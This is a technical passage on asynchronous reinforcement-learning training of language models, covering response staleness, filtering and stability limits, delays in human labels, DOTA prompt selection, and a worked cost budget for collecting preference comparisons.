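In synchronous training, the policy cannot update until the whole batch of responses is ready, and the next batch cannot start until the update finishes. Lambert notes that one very long response can delay everything else. Asynchronous training runs generation and training at the same time on separate GPUs, with a slightly older copy of the policy generating the next batch while the policy trains on the current one.

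If generation takes $g$ seconds and training takes $t$, overlapping them shortens a step from $g + t$ to the larger of the two, which can at most double the speed. For the chatbot, the step should have fallen from 54 to 33 seconds, but it took 39 because the two processes slowed each other down and had to exchange responses and weights. The whole run fell from 213 to 154 minutes, and both final policies had a 57.2% win rate against human-written answers, with GPT-4o as the judge. (Another table in the paper gives 230 and 142 minutes, so the exact gain is uncertain.) The maths model's training time fell from 218 to 129 minutes, with 52.6% of test answers correct instead of 52.2%.

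Larger gains need another explanation. The step that fell from 97 to 26 seconds also stopped waiting for the slowest response in each batch. *Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a method in which a model learns from a version of itself ran 2.1 to 2.3 times faster, but that set-up also sent only a small set of updated weights to the generating GPUs. Limiting the age of the responses reduced this higher speed by 1% to 11%, depending on the model.

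Asynchronous training needs more memory because the generating GPUs hold a second copy of the policy. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) points out that this doesn't double total memory, since only the training side stores the optimiser's data. At two bytes per parameter, a copy of an 8-billion-parameter policy takes 16 gigabytes.

Generation and training can partly overlap without any stale responses. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes a pipeline that trains on each response as it finishes but stays strictly on-policy. The weights must stay fixed until the whole batch is done, so the slowest response still delays the update.

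### How stale responses can become

Researchers measure a response's staleness by counting the updates to the policy since the response was generated. Noukhovitch and colleagues varied staleness by generating $N$ batches of 512 responses at once and then updating the model $N$ times, so the last batch was $N-1$ updates old when it was used. They trained models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. As a substitute for human preferences, they used a larger reward model to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

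With PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, win rates differed little between $N=1$ and $N=2$ but fell steadily at higher values. The policy still followed the same trade-off between win rate and distance from the starting model, but moved along it more slowly. Online DPO was the most robust to stale responses and the only method to learn a reasonable amount at $N=64$. Larger policies were also more robust, but larger reward models did not help.

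Li and colleagues found that much smaller lags slowed early learning on mathematical reasoning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on responses at most $k$ updates old, and learning slowed more as $k$ rose, most clearly at $k=8$. They then compared three training methods by the best average accuracy each reached within 300 steps on six sets of competition problems.

| Training | Single answers | Several turns, running code |
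|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1% | 45.1% |
| Asynchronous, unfiltered | 36.3% | 29.2% |
| Asynchronous, with stale responses filtered out | 41.3% | 47.9% |

The filter relies on dividing staleness into two parts:

$$\text{staleness} = \underbrace{\text{updates while the model writes}}_{\text{generation}} + \underbrace{\text{updates while the response waits}}_{\text{waiting}}.$$

When finished responses pile up, they become more outdated with every update, and the backlog does not help training. The filter, PACE, therefore discards a share of responses equal to the surplus as a fraction of the pool. If 120 are waiting and the target is 90, it aims to discard a quarter. It starts with those that have waited longest, but more readily keeps a response that took long to generate if the current policy still assigns its text about the same probability. Without this allowance, it would mostly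 discard answers to hard problems. A step with the filter took 28 seconds.

The tolerable lag also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the policy. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied both for Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Training stayed stable as long as

$$S\,\eta \lesssim c,$$

where $S$ is the number of updates between refreshes of the generating copy, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $c$ depends on the model and set-up. Refreshing a quarter as often therefore requires a learning rate about four times lower. In runs that did collapse, halving the learning rate roughly doubled the number of updates before it happened. A short test can therefore make an unstable setting look safe.

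Corrections can extend the limit. A common one weights each old response by how much likelier it is under the current policy than under the one that wrote it. As the policies drift apart, a few responses get enormous weights. If 63 responses have weight 1 and one has weight 63, the batch gives about as much information as four equally weighted responses:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{126^2}{63^2 + 63} \approx 3.9.$$

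Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, lower the learning rate when this number falls, and report stable training with responses 128 updates old. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple method designed for old responses matched or beat GRPO on competition maths and code. The safe lag depends on the method, but a lag of one or two updates seems to do little harm, while plain methods can already lose accuracy at a lag of about eight.

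### When human labels arrive days late

These experiments used instant scores from programs or reward models, but human labels take far longer. The chatbot took 39 seconds per update, so a five-minute comparison would arrive about eight updates late even if an annotator started at once. A one-day delay would equal about 2,200 updates, and a one-week delay about 15,500. At the same rate, the 128 updates that Huang and colleagues tested would take 83 minutes.

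More annotators could shorten the queue, but a developer would need about 490 people working at once to supply 64 five-minute comparisons every 39 seconds. Asynchronous training removes idle time when two processes run at similar speeds, but it can't make up for one process being hundreds of times slower than the other.

A developer who receives labels weekly would either pause policy training or continue it against the reward model. If training continues, the policy can learn from fresh responses that are scored instantly, but the reward model becomes outdated. The asynchronous experiments don't measure the effect of an outdated reward model, because their scorers never change.

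The closest evidence comes from experiments with large batches. At $N=64$, Noukhovitch and colleagues generated 32,768 responses at a time, so a whole run had only four rounds. The 2.8-billion-parameter policy still came close to its best result with online DPO. Asghari and colleagues also found that retraining after every 25,600 simulated labels did much better than collecting all the labels in advance, and that shorter periods helped more. Both results suggest a few large rounds can work. But the simulated preferences stayed the same throughout, whereas Meta's reward models went out of date within about a month.

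Noukhovitch and colleagues also tested using the waiting time to make two or three updates on each batch instead of one. This raised win rates for the two smaller policies but moved the policies further from the starting model. Filtering like PACE's would have to happen before labelling, since discarding a response that someone has already compared wastes the label.

### Choosing prompts before generating

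Most selection methods generate responses to every prompt and then discard many of the pairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (2026), choose the prompts first. Their method, DOTA, works as follows:

1. Generate pairs for a random 3% of the prompts, and use them to train an embedding model to place prompts close together if they lead to similar pairs.
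2. Group all the prompts into clusters, about 125 for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset.
3. Take some prompts from the cluster with the highest score, generate two responses to each and have a reward model label them.
4. Compute $\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ for each pair. This is large when the policy finds the losing response much likelier than the winning one.
5. Update the cluster's score, which is the average of these values plus a bonus that shrinks the more often the method has drawn from the cluster. Repeat from step 3 until there are pairs for 30% of the prompts, then train with DPO.

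The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after three iterations. Computation is in units of $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations, and the last two columns give average scores.

| Prompts used | Computation | Tests with fixed answers | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 19.8 | 42.4% | 62.0% |
| Generate for all, train on the best 30% of pairs | 10.8 | 42.7% | 61.8% |
| 30%, chosen by DOTA | 6.0 | 42.8% | 61.9% |
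| 30%, chosen at random | 5.8 | 39.3% | 57.2% |

DOTA cut computation to less than a third with no clear loss of quality. The saving came from using fewer prompts, since choosing them at random took just as little computation, but choosing them carefully preserved the scores. The table also allows a rough estimate of the share of computation spent generating and scoring responses. Dropping 70% of the training saved 9.0 units, so full training takes about 12.9 units and generating and scoring take about 6.9, or 35% of the total. The same calculation gives 37% and 42% for two smaller models.

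Zhang and colleagues justify the selection score by showing that the size of a DPO update depends on the gradient of the log-probability difference. They then treat a large difference as a sign of a large gradient, which doesn't follow, so the support for the score is mainly experimental. The score also adds up log-probabilities over tokens, so it tends to favour pairs in which the winner is longer.

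With human annotators, DOTA would save far more on labels than on computing, because it needs labels for only 30% of the prompts. But it needs the labels from one cluster before it can choose the next, so slow labeling would delay the selection.

When training is slower than generation, the spare generation time can be used to sample more responses. Noukhovitch and colleagues sampled four responses per prompt instead of two and trained only on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The 2.8-billion-parameter model then reached the same win rate in half as many steps, about 2.5 times faster than synchronous training, but moved further from its starting point.

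### A worked budget

Suppose a developer samples 16 candidates of 500 tokens for each of 10,000 prompts and chooses 10,000 comparisons from them. At five minutes each, the comparisons take 833 hours. They would cost $13,000 at Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of $1.30 per human comparison, or £10,000 at the £12 an hour that *DxHF* paid its participants. A vendor would probably charge more.

The candidates total 80 million tokens. The chatbot's figures imply about 3,500 tokens a second on one H100, if a batch of 256 means 256 responses. At that rate, sampling would take about 6.3 GPU-hours and cost $19 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. Banerjee and colleagues' cost of one cent per synthetic comparison covers a prompt, two responses and the judge's verdicts. Assigning all of it to the responses, at half a cent each, gives a much more cautious estimate of $800, which is still only 6% of the cost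 of labelling.

The next table uses the cautious figure. It treats near-ties as worthless and gives the cost of each remaining comparison.

| Candidates per prompt | Sampling | Sampling and labels | Cost if 25% are near-ties | Cost if 50% are near-ties | Cost if 75% are near-ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $100 | $13,100 | $1.75 | $2.62 | $5.24 |
| 4 | $200 | $13,200 | $1.76 | $2.64 | $5.28 |
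| 16 | $800 | $13,800 | $1.84 | $2.76 | $5.52 |
| 64 | $3,200 | $16,200 | $2.16 | $3.24 | $6.48 |

Extra candidates slightly raise the cost per useful comparison if the share of near-ties stays the same, but lower it if selection reduces that share even a little. If choosing from 16 candidates cuts near-ties from 50% to 25%, a useful comparison costs $1.84 instead of $2.62.

More generally, let $L$ be the price of a label and $g$ the price of a response. Sampling $k$ candidates instead of two pays if it reduces the number of labels needed by more than

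$$1 - \frac{2g + L}{kg + L}.$$

At these prices, the threshold is 5% for 16 candidates and 19% for 64. Asghari and colleagues' tenfold saving is far above both. If that saving held with people, 1,000 comparisons with 16 candidates would cost $1,380.

Large candidate sets help most when the policy has narrowed. Suppose it gives the same answer 99% of the time, and only a pair with two different answers is useful. Two candidates differ for 2% of prompts, so each useful comparison costs about $66. The cost falls to $9.30 with 16 candidates and $3.40 with 64. A developer who can detect duplicates automatically can save more by labeling only the prompts that produced different answers. Each useful comparison then costs less than $2 with any of these numbers of candidates, as long as there are plenty of prompts.

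Splitting the 10,000 comparisons into more rounds costs little money but can add weeks of delay. A training run like the chatbot's uses about 21 GPU-hours, or $62 at the assumed price, so an extra round pays for itself if it saves 48 labels. Fifty annotators could finish all the comparisons in about 17 working hours each, but with weekly deliveries each round takes a week, so ten rounds take ten weeks. A seven-day live test after every round would double that.

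AI labels change this balance. If labels were free, sampling 16 candidates per prompt instead of two would be worthwhile only if it cut the number of prompts needed by at least a factor of eight. Methods such as DOTA that avoid generating responses would then be more valuable.
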